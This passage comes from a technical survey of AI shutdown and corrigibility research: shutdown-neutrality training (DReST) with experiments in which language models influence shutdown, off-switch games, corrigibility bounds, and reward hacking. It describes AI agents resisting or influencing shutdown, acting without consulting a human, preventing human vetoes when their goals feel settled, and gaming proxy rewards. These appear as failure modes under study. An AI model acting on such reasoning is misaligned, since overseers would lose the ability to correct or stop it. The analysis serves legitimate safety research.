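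Interfering with the button has an expected utility of 8.4, against 7 for leaving it alone. Thornley's agent instead adds up the values without weighting them by probability. It gets 14 for leaving the button alone and 12 for interfering, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley and colleagues argue that a capable agent would avoid interfering, because doing so resembles flipping a coin to decide something and then paying to bias the coin.

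This protection also depends on interfering lowering the agent's utility. If interfering didn't lower it at either length, the sums would be equal and a small error could make interfering look better. But the agent never has to compare the value of carrying on with the value of stopping, the comparison that went wrong at 8.1.

### Training networks to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues train agents towards POST with a reward scheme called DReST. An agent plays the same small maze many times, with no memory of earlier rounds. The maze contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns:

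λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a run of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected at that length, and λ is a constant such as 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first four rounds. In the fifth, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9², or 0.81, and a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. This rewards variety, but an agent with no memory can't take turns between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for such an agent picks a length at random and then collects as much as it can.

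Their first agents, in 2024, used a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. After 131,072 rounds, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the delay button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the best coin available at whichever length they had chosen.

They also tested how exact the reward has to be, by leaving out the division by m and varying the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality, measured as the entropy of the choice between two lengths, can be at most 1 bit. It stayed above 0.5 bits for coin values from 0.1 to 10. At 0.5 bits, an agent chooses the less common length about 11% of the time. So neutrality degraded gracefully, at least in this very simple maze, because a tenfold mismatch biased the agents' choices but didn't make them choose the same length every time. DReST tolerates the mismatch because every repetition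 of a length lowers the reward for choosing it again.

Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training maze. Networks with an ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0, while DReST networks reached 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another. The DReST networks also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary networks, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting.

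The same researchers trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B on multiple-choice descriptions of mazes. On 1,000 new questions, the DReST model chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times. In another test of 100 questions, the model could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It chose to influence the overseer 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on an ordinary reward.

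A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and everyday tasks instead of mazes. During training, each question offered good and bad versions of both a short run and a long run. The researchers then asked 500 questions of a kind the models had not trained on. Each offered a choice like the one between 14 and 12 above, where influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every run length.

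| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions where influencing was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

More randomness alone would have moved the probabilities towards 0.5, but Llama's moved away, so the models had learned something that carried over to a new kind of decision. But an agent that fitted the theorem would influence shutdown with probability 0. At 0.30 per decision, a model that samples its answers independently would influence shutdown at least once in ten decisions about 97% of the time. The questions also spelled out the options and their costs, whereas a model working on a real task would have to identify them itself.

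Thorstad also objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares it only with runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They expect neutral agents to do better when shutdown times are uncertain, because they would then maximize utility as if they had no influence over those times. They have not yet tested this.

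POST also leaves a version of the machinery problem unsolved. According to a comment published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an agent that satisfies POST would create other agents if doing so looked worthwhile at every trajectory length, and POST alone does not guarantee that those agents would allow shutdown. The comment also gives two reasons for optimism: exact copies would inherit the training, and a neutral agent would not use extra resources to hide what it was doing.

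### Indifference without a utility function

*Human Control* (2023) defines utility indifference as an algorithm that takes a normal utility function and a shutdown utility function and adds a compensating reward. Programmers have neither function to work with in a trained language model, so developers who want the model to be indifferent to shutdown need another definition.

Developers could include the compensation in the training reward by estimating the reward a model could have received for finishing its task and giving it that amount when it shuts down. But if that amount were consistently slightly too high, training would keep pushing the model towards shutdown, and enough training could produce the same one-sided behaviour as a compensation of 8.1. DReST avoids this by reducing the reward for whichever trajectory length the model has been choosing.

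Thornley and colleagues define an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Researchers can measure this behaviour in a network without knowing what goes on inside it. But a language model's randomness depends partly on its settings. If developers set a model to always give its most likely answer, a model that is split 51 to 49 between two options appears to have a firm preference.

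A better test is whether a network gives up anything to change when it shuts down, because this comes closer to what matters for safety. A network that gives up nothing is indifferent by this test. The 2026 experiments measured this directly and included control questions to find out what the models had learned. Qwen's choices mostly matched the theory. It favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its score at every length, was close to evenly split when that made no difference, and leaned slightly against it when that lowered the score. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. It may have learned to leave shutdown alone, which operators might like just as well, but Thornley's theorem does not describe such an agent.

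## Off-switch games: deferring to a human out of uncertainty

An off-switch game gives an agent a reason to want its off switch to work, because the person holding the switch knows something the agent does not. Utility indifference instead tries to stop the agent from caring whether anyone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced off-switch games with a model of one robot, one human and one decision.

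### Why an uncertain robot waits

The robot wants whatever the human wants, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, which may be negative, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch. The payoff is U.
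- Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human either lets the robot go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting always pays the larger of U and 0. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

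Δ is the expected harm that the human prevents if the robot would otherwise act, or the expected benefit that the human allows if the robot would otherwise switch itself off. Δ is therefore never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good does best by waiting.

The robot waits because the human's choice gives it information about U, so that choice has to depend on U. If lightning operated the switch, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Uncertainty alone is not enough either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were certain.

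### How much human error the robot tolerates

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth:

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Waiting beats acting by 10(1 − p − e), so when p is above one half, waiting is best only if e is at most 1 − p.

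| Robot's confidence p | Acting | Waiting, no human error | Waiting, 5% human error | Highest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

The robot estimates that it has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so it defers to a human who is wrong no more often than that. If the human is wrong more often, the robot considers a veto more likely to be a human mistake than a sign of a bad action.

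Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the robot's confidence may be unjustified. Suppose it believes its actions are good 99% of the time when they are good only 80% of the time, and the human errs 5% of the time. Waiting is really worth 7.5 and acting 6, but the robot calculates 9.4 for waiting and 9.8 for acting, so it acts.

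The tolerable error rate also depends on how much each kind of mistake loses. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that could book Alice an expensive hotel. The booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so the assistant is 90% sure she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and waiting for a reliable answer is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. This limit is much lower than the table's 10% because an unwanted booking loses only 5 on average, while missing a wanted one loses 45. Neth notes that an answer can mislead because the assistant mishears it, or because people lie about what they want, even to themselves.

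Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more favourable model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the human misjudges an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, but an action worth 10 only once in 22,000. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

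Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the human's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

In the game, a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If designers make it more uncertain than that, it has a stronger incentive to wait but is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

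### Mistakes the robot does not consider possible

The theorem assumes that the robot's probabilities correctly describe what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how one programming mistake can break this assumption. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In one robot in ten, a programmer has mistakenly typed a plus sign, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

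The faulty robot prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ changes its choice. A shutdown button does not help either, because the robot expects to gain by ignoring it. When θ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robots can earn in the remaining games.

The robot was uncertain about θ but not about the sign, which the human needed to correct. The paper's alternative is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else, which earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Only one small module then has to be correct, rather than the entire prior and reward function. But a faulty robot will still avoid the place where the button works if it can.

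### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption while keeping a rational human, shared goals and correct probabilities. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

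| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person cannot tell which code it has. The person then does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows from the request that the code is modern, and can refuse exactly when it would crash the computer. The average payoff rises to 7/4, although in a quarter of cases the assistant runs code that the person would have stopped.

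A better-informed person can make the assistant ask less often. In a second example, the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant does best by always asking. If the person sees the full number, the assistant does best by asking about only one of two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the assistant less information makes it defer less.

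If the assistant can report everything it has observed, always waiting is again one of the best strategies. In the file example, full reporting would bring the average payoff to 2. But a partial improvement in communication can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the assistant one more message changes its best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Real assistants can probably report only some of what they observe. One that has read a million lines of code cannot pass on everything it learned to someone who has a minute to approve a change.

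### When an agent has reason not to ask

The argument for waiting closely resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Neth points out that the theorem applies only to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their probabilities correctly. An agent that follows a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because the information could be misleading.

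An agent may also doubt its own updating. Exact updating is too slow for large problems, so real agents have to approximate it. If an agent assigns any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly, there is some decision for which it does better to refuse free information. This result shows only that such decisions exist, not how often a real assistant would face one.

Even an agent that values information might not defer to a human. If Alice's answers mislead 2% of the time, the assistant is willing to listen to her but will book the hotel whatever she says. Whether it obeys her depends on its prior. Neth considers this a serious problem because the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those values is presumably just as hard.

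Asking may also lower the robot's payoff. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, a robot that is 99% confident its action is good gains only 0.1 by consulting a perfect human, so it acts alone if asking lowers its payoff by more than that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if asking lowers the payoff at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

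Benavoli and colleagues also model the learning that the original game left out. The human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as preferences between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot uses them to estimate the human's utility function. The earlier paper *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) modeled an irrational human as someone who minimizes utility, which Benavoli and colleagues find counterintuitive. In their model, the human instead makes random errors, mostly when choosing between options of similar value.

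Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty in different ways made similar decisions. A fourth, which kept only its best estimate, never deferred. The researchers treat the fourth robot as equivalent to one that uses a neural network, and they advise against building assistants on models that do not measure uncertainty. But they did not train a neural network in the simulations. The fourth robot never deferred because it had no uncertainty, whereas a trained network may represent uncertainty in some form.

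### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards waiting directly. The agent plays a version of Garber and colleagues' game in which it can also send messages, and its utility is a weighted sum of five terms:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing how likely the off switch is to work.
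3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how achievable a range of other goals would be.
5. Task reward: ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The weights are large enough that gains on the lower terms can't make up for acting without permission. Suppose B is 1, the low-impact penalty is either 0 or 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An agent that waits instead of acting alone gains 14 from the first term. At worst it loses 8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task, or 13 in total, so it always waits.

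Nayebi proves that an agent that maximizes this sum waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty. The result holds however information is divided and however irrational the human is, so it avoids the problems identified by Neth and by Garber and colleagues. The agent no longer needs to be uncertain, because the first term gives it a reason to wait.

But the quality of the outcome now depends on the overseer. Nayebi gives the example of an action worth −2 when shutting down is worth −1. If the overseer approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent produces an outcome worth −2 every time. Nayebi borrows two conditions from *Human Control* to guarantee that the human benefits. The overseer must stop every action that looks worse than shutting down, and shutting down at the start must not be harmful.

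Nayebi also allows for errors. Let ε_model be the largest error in the agent's learned version of the weighted sum, and let ε_ctrl be how far its plans fall short of the best possible. The probability that it acts without permission, lies or incurs an impact penalty is then at most:

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4 × ε_model)

The three Δs are safety margins that follow from the weights. The first is the 14 − 13 = 1 calculated above, and the others are 3 and 1. With perfect planning and an ε_model of 0.001, the bound is about 0.9%. Halving ε_model halves the bound, so the guarantee degrades gracefully.

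ε_model is hard to measure. The paper's abstract describes it as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every situation. A network can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in rare cases, which was also the problem with learned base distributions for quantilizers. The weights in the example add up to 20, so an error of 0.00005 in each term could produce a total error of 0.001. Nayebi suggests using factual-accuracy tests for the truthfulness term in language models. If such a test accepts a single lie, the term is off by 2, which is 40,000 times the 0.00005 error above.

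The guarantee is weaker when the agent makes a series of decisions. The proof then has to rule out the agent breaking a rule now to gain more later, so it requires each margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). M is the largest absolute value that one round's score can have, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next round's score relative to the current one. M equals the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B, so it is 20 in the example. Nayebi concludes that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 in a case like this one. For higher values, he proposes capping the size of rewards, known as clipping.

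The limit is in fact lower. The third margin is at most α₄, the weight on low impact. M is at least the sum of the first four weights, which is more than 4α₄ because the other three are all larger. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ < 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a reward two rounds away counts for about 1% of an immediate one, so the agent could hardly plan a long task. Capping only the task reward would not help, because the calculation holds even if that reward is always zero.

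The bound also grows by a factor of 1/γ each round. With γ = 0.05, a bound of 0.1% in the first round becomes 2% in the second and 40% in the third. From the fourth round on, it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. These limits may reflect the proof's assumptions more than the agent's behavior, since the proof assumes that one safe choice could reduce the agent's payoff by the maximum possible amount in every later round. A real agent might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

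The theorem also requires any agents that the agent creates to inherit the same five terms. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate the rules.

### Language-model assistants

Developers typically train an assistant with a reward model fitted to people's choices between two responses. Neth says that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind these assistants, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. An assistant might still behave roughly like the robot in the game if its training gave it similar incentives.

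Whether a trained assistant would ask clarifying questions would depend on what graders scored during training. Suppose half of users want a short answer and half want a long one. If graders score one response at a time, the score for a clarifying question doesn't include the better answer it would have led to. The assistant is then like the agent that cannot learn more about its reward, and it asks questions only as often as graders like them. If graders scored whole conversations, asking could increase the assistant's reward, as it does in the game.

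A language model's probabilities describe the text it is likely to write. If a user asks it to delete the old backups, it might have a 70% chance of starting to delete files and a 30% chance of asking which ones. That 70% need not be the probability that the user wants any particular file deleted. Even if it were, a model that samples its response would delete files 70% of the time. If the robot in the game were 70% sure and the human rarely made mistakes, it would ask every time.

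Comparisons alone also don't show how much a person prefers one option to another, as Benavoli and colleagues note. The robot needs this information. In the hotel example, the assistant's tolerance for misleading answers depended on the size of the possible gains and losses. Noisy comparisons give some indication of size, since people disagree more often about options that are close in value.

Nobody chooses an assistant's prior in the way the theorem assumes. An assistant's assumptions about a new user come from its pretraining text, the raters' comparisons and its instructions. Developers can change all of these, but they can't read the resulting prior from the weights and check it. If the raters consistently rewarded a bad habit, the assistant could be as confident in its mistake as the robot with the wrong sign.

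The assistant receives a stop command as more text, and it might obey for two reasons. It could treat the command as evidence that its action was unwanted, or it could have learned a habit of stopping when told. Researchers could distinguish these by telling the assistant that the user often presses stop by mistake. An assistant that treats the command as evidence would become more willing to continue, while one with a firm habit would still stop. Operators might well prefer the habit, which resembles the hard-coded shutdown module, but the off-switch theorem gives no guarantee for it.

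An assistant could also regard its goal as settled. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that if such an agent sees nothing to learn from people overruling it, their power to do so can only hinder it. This applies even if its goal is human welfare. The agent would have no reason to eliminate people, but it could have a reason to prevent them from ever using their veto. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain of its objective, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational enough. How common settled goals are among trained systems is disputed, and Clark considers it an open question whether frontier models represent shutdown as a hindrance at all.

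In the 2026 experiments by Cullen and colleagues, neither language model consistently deferred to the human or resisted shutdown before its special training. But the robot in the off-switch game waits because it is uncertain what the human wants. The questions in these experiments stated the payoffs outright, which left little such uncertainty.

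## What happens when assumptions are only approximately true

The robot in the off-switch game can tolerate a human who occasionally makes mistakes, whereas a robot built on utility indifference may start resisting shutdown because its compensation is 7.9 instead of 8. The two cases differ in whether the worst harm an error in an assumption can cause shrinks to zero as the error does, and in how fast it shrinks.

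Let ε be the size of the error and H(ε) the worst harm that an error of that size can cause. The guarantee degrades gracefully if H(ε) goes to zero as ε does. It is knife-edge if H(ε) stays above some fixed positive amount for every ε greater than zero. Even a guarantee that degrades gracefully can allow a small error to cause great harm. If H(ε) = K × ε, an error of one in a million hardly matters when K is 10, but it is disastrous when K is a million. K often grows with how long or how often the system runs.

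### Numerical bounds in cryptography

Cryptographers deal with small errors by calculating an attacker's advantage as a number. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) gives upper bounds on this advantage for several popular encryption methods. It also gives attacks that match the bounds, so the bounds are close to the best possible. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, 2026) collects similar bounds for methods that internet protocols use today.

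One of these methods, AES-GCM, combines each 128-bit block of data with a block of pseudorandom bits. Under a single key, the pseudorandom blocks never repeat, but truly random blocks occasionally would. An attacker who has seen n blocks can look for repeats among about n²/2 pairs, and two truly random blocks match with probability 2^(−128). The attacker's advantage is therefore at most about n²/2^129, which quadruples when the amount of data doubles. If messages are about 1,500 bytes long and the advantage must stay below 2^(−50), or about one in a quadrillion, one key can encrypt about six billion messages. Encrypting ten times as many messages raises the bound to only about one in ten trillion.

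AES-GCM, like WPA2, requires that a nonce never repeat under the same key. A single repeat among those six billion messages seriously weakens both secrecy and protection against forgery. A variant called AES-GCM-SIV tolerates some reuse, so designers can sometimes change a system so that it no longer needs an assumption to hold exactly.

A bound can also be too weak to be useful. When a reduction uses an attack to solve a hard problem, it may take much longer than the attack or succeed less often. Koblitz and Menezes call the combined loss the tightness gap. Suppose the hard problem takes 2^128 steps. With no gap, an attack must take about as long, but with a gap of 2^40, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^88 steps. With a gap above 2^128, the guaranteed minimum is less than one step, so the proof doesn't rule out any attack.

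Gaps this large do occur. Some newer cryptosystems rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A theorem by Oded Regev shows that anyone who could solve typical cases of one lattice problem could use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of another. For one reasonable choice of key size, Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of 2^504. They also examined the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces pseudorandom bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo n. Some people read its proof as allowing the generator to output nine bits per squaring when n is 768 bits long. With actual numbers in one version of the proof, the upper limit on the attacker's running time is a huge negative number, so the guarantee covers no possible attacker.

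A loose reduction does not make a system insecure, because someone may later find a tighter proof. But it leaves room for attacks. The designers of a signature scheme called MQDSS proved it secure for sufficiently large keys and chose key sizes meant to make forgery take 2^128 operations. In 2019 other researchers found a forgery attack that takes 2^95, about eight billion times fewer. The attack was consistent with the proof, which did not cover any particular key size. People still use such proofs to argue that particular systems are secure. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes a recent argument that ML-KEM, a lattice-based standard, is safe enough to use without an older method alongside it. That argument rests partly on a reduction of this kind.

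Nayebi's bound for corrigible agents has the same weakness when it passes 100% after a few rounds. The agent might be dangerous by then, or the bound might just be loose, and we can't tell which from the theorem.

### Zero correlation and zero information

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that theorists should look for definitions that hold up however hard someone tries to exploit them. His example is a secure device that might leak its internal signals by radio. If engineers design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, a clever listener may still extract information with more complicated statistics. No listener can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal if the two have zero mutual information.

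Suppose the device sends a radio signal of +1 or −1 at random when a secret bit is 0, and +2 or −2 at random when the bit is 1. The average signal is 0 in both cases, so the correlation between the signal and the bit is zero. But the square of the signal is 1 when the bit is 0 and 4 when the bit is 1, so it always reveals the bit. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity can reduce uncertainty about another by any method, and it is zero only if the two are independent. With a one-time pad, the mutual information between a message and its ciphertext is zero. Wentworth calls a definition like mutual information a "True Name", and hopes to find others for concepts such as goals, optimization and corrigibility.

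Critics have replied that engineers can neither achieve nor confirm a mutual information of exactly zero. Every physical device leaks a little, and a finite set of measurements cannot prove that a device leaks nothing. For example, two independent fair coins, each tossed three times, might both land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from those tosses is well above zero, although the true value is zero.

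Whether this objection is serious depends on how much harm a very small leak can do. Suppose each observation lets a listener guess a fixed secret bit correctly 51% of the time, with independent errors. The listener makes n observations and goes with the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most:

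exp(−2n × 0.01²)

This falls to 1% when n is about 23,000. At one observation per millisecond, that takes 23 seconds. If each guess is right only 50.1% of the time, the listener needs 100 times as many observations, which takes 38 minutes. Any such leak eventually reveals the bit, so the critics are right that secrecy against a listener with unlimited time requires exactly zero leakage.

However, engineers can limit the number of observations. Each observation in the 51% example carries about 0.0002 nats of mutual information, and n observations carry at most n times as much. A listener with I nats of information about an evenly random bit can guess it by any method with probability at most 1/2 + √(I/2). After 100 observations, this limit is 60%. If the device then replaces the secret, the listener's chance of guessing each secret never exceeds 60%. For the same reason, protocols replace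 AES-GCM keys before they reach the limits Günther lists.

Wentworth was right to use mutual information, even though engineers can't reduce it to zero. A small mutual information limits what any analysis of the signal can reveal, whereas even zero correlation limits only one kind of analysis. But keeping either quantity small doesn't prevent leaks through a channel that the engineers did not measure, such as the device's vibrations.

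### Errors that build up over time

Small errors can also build up when an agent plans with an imperfect model of its environment. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how wrong the agent's estimate of its future reward can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is γ. The effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it is also the largest possible total reward. If the model puts at most a fraction δ of the probability on the wrong next state at every step, the lemma limits the error in the estimated total to:

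γ × δ × H²

The horizon appears squared because the agent can go wrong at any of about H steps, and each mistake can affect about H later rewards. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an error in the predicted rewards is less serious because the horizon multiplies it only once.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof counts some errors more than once. After the predicted and actual paths have separated, further mistakes cannot separate them again. The chance that they are still together after t steps is at least (1 − δ)^t, which leads to a smaller bound:

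H − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.001, meaning that the model misplaces a tenth of a percent of the probability at each step, the two bounds are:

| Effective horizon (and largest possible total reward) | Older bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

At a horizon of 10,000, the older bound is ten times the largest reward the agent could get, so it guarantees nothing, like a reduction with a gap of 2^504. The newer bound never exceeds the maximum reward, but it allows an error of 91% of that maximum. An agent that chooses the best plan according to its model can lose up to twice the bound. At a horizon of 100, that is about 18 out of 100.

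No better proof can reduce these figures, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches their bound exactly. In it, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but its model predicts that at each step it will slip, with probability δ, into a state that gives 0 forever. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from training the model differently. The worst case also depends on the agent being unable to undo the slip. If it could recover, the same model error would usually cause a much smaller loss.

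### Rewards that are nearly right

The simulation lemma requires a model that is accurate in every state. A similar condition applies to proxy rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if a change in policy that increases the expected proxy reward never reduces the expected true reward.

In the paper's main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Always cleaning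 only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can randomize its choices in any proportion, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equally good. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not avoid this result. If the agent has a finite list of policies, as the robot does when it can't randomize, some less trivial unhackable proxy always exists. A language model that samples its answers is closer to the robot that can randomize.

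Under this definition, a proxy that is only slightly wrong is still hackable. But the definition doesn't measure how much harm the hacking does. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward for every policy, then a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward by at most 2ε. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which hacking occurs only if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy.

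The 2ε limit is of little use if developers know only the average error on their training data. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one kind of response, which makes up one in a million of its training examples and which it scores one point too high. Its average error on the training data is a millionth of a point, but if a policy learns to write only that kind of response, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is one point. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a general bound that multiplies the training error by an "amplification factor", which grows as the policy moves away from the training data. In the example above, a quantilizer that used the training data as its base distribution, with q = 0.01, would have an average error of at most a ten-thousandth of a point.

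A network can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a robot should fetch a key, and the key is next to a lamp in all but one in a thousand training rooms. A robot that always goes to the lamp succeeds 99.9% of the time, and training that stops within 1% of the optimum may not correct it. In a building where keys are never next to lamps, it always fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that maximizing average reward can leave this kind of error in place, but that a policy avoids it if training comes close to minimizing the largest expected shortfall in any situation. The lamp-seeking robot has a large shortfall in the rare rooms, where it fails completely. This remedy is similar to replacing correlation with mutual information, because both use a measure that is small only if the possible harm is small. But training then has to find the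 situations where the robot does worst.

Learning a reward from people's behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, can be even more fragile. It needs a model of how people's choices reflect what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors in the learned reward on a scale from 0, where it ranks all policies correctly, to 1, where it can reverse the ranking. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how actions change the environment, no guarantee can keep the error below 0.5. For a large class of models of human choice, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead to an error in the learned reward close to 1.

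A loan shows how a slightly wrong discount factor can mislead a learner. A person with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent to receiving 990 now and repaying 1,000 at the next step. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.98 calculates that this loan is worth 990 − 980 = 10 to the person. Because the person is indifferent, the learner infers that borrowing must have a hidden drawback worth 10. This imaginary drawback grows in proportion to the loan. If the two discount factors differ at all, a large enough loan makes the mistake outweigh everything else the person cares about.

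Some mistakes are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that this is true of any error in the temperature of a common model of noisy choice, which sets how random the choices are. The error multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The negative results also describe the worst case over a very wide range of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower range might avoid some of these results, provided it still includes what the person actually wants.

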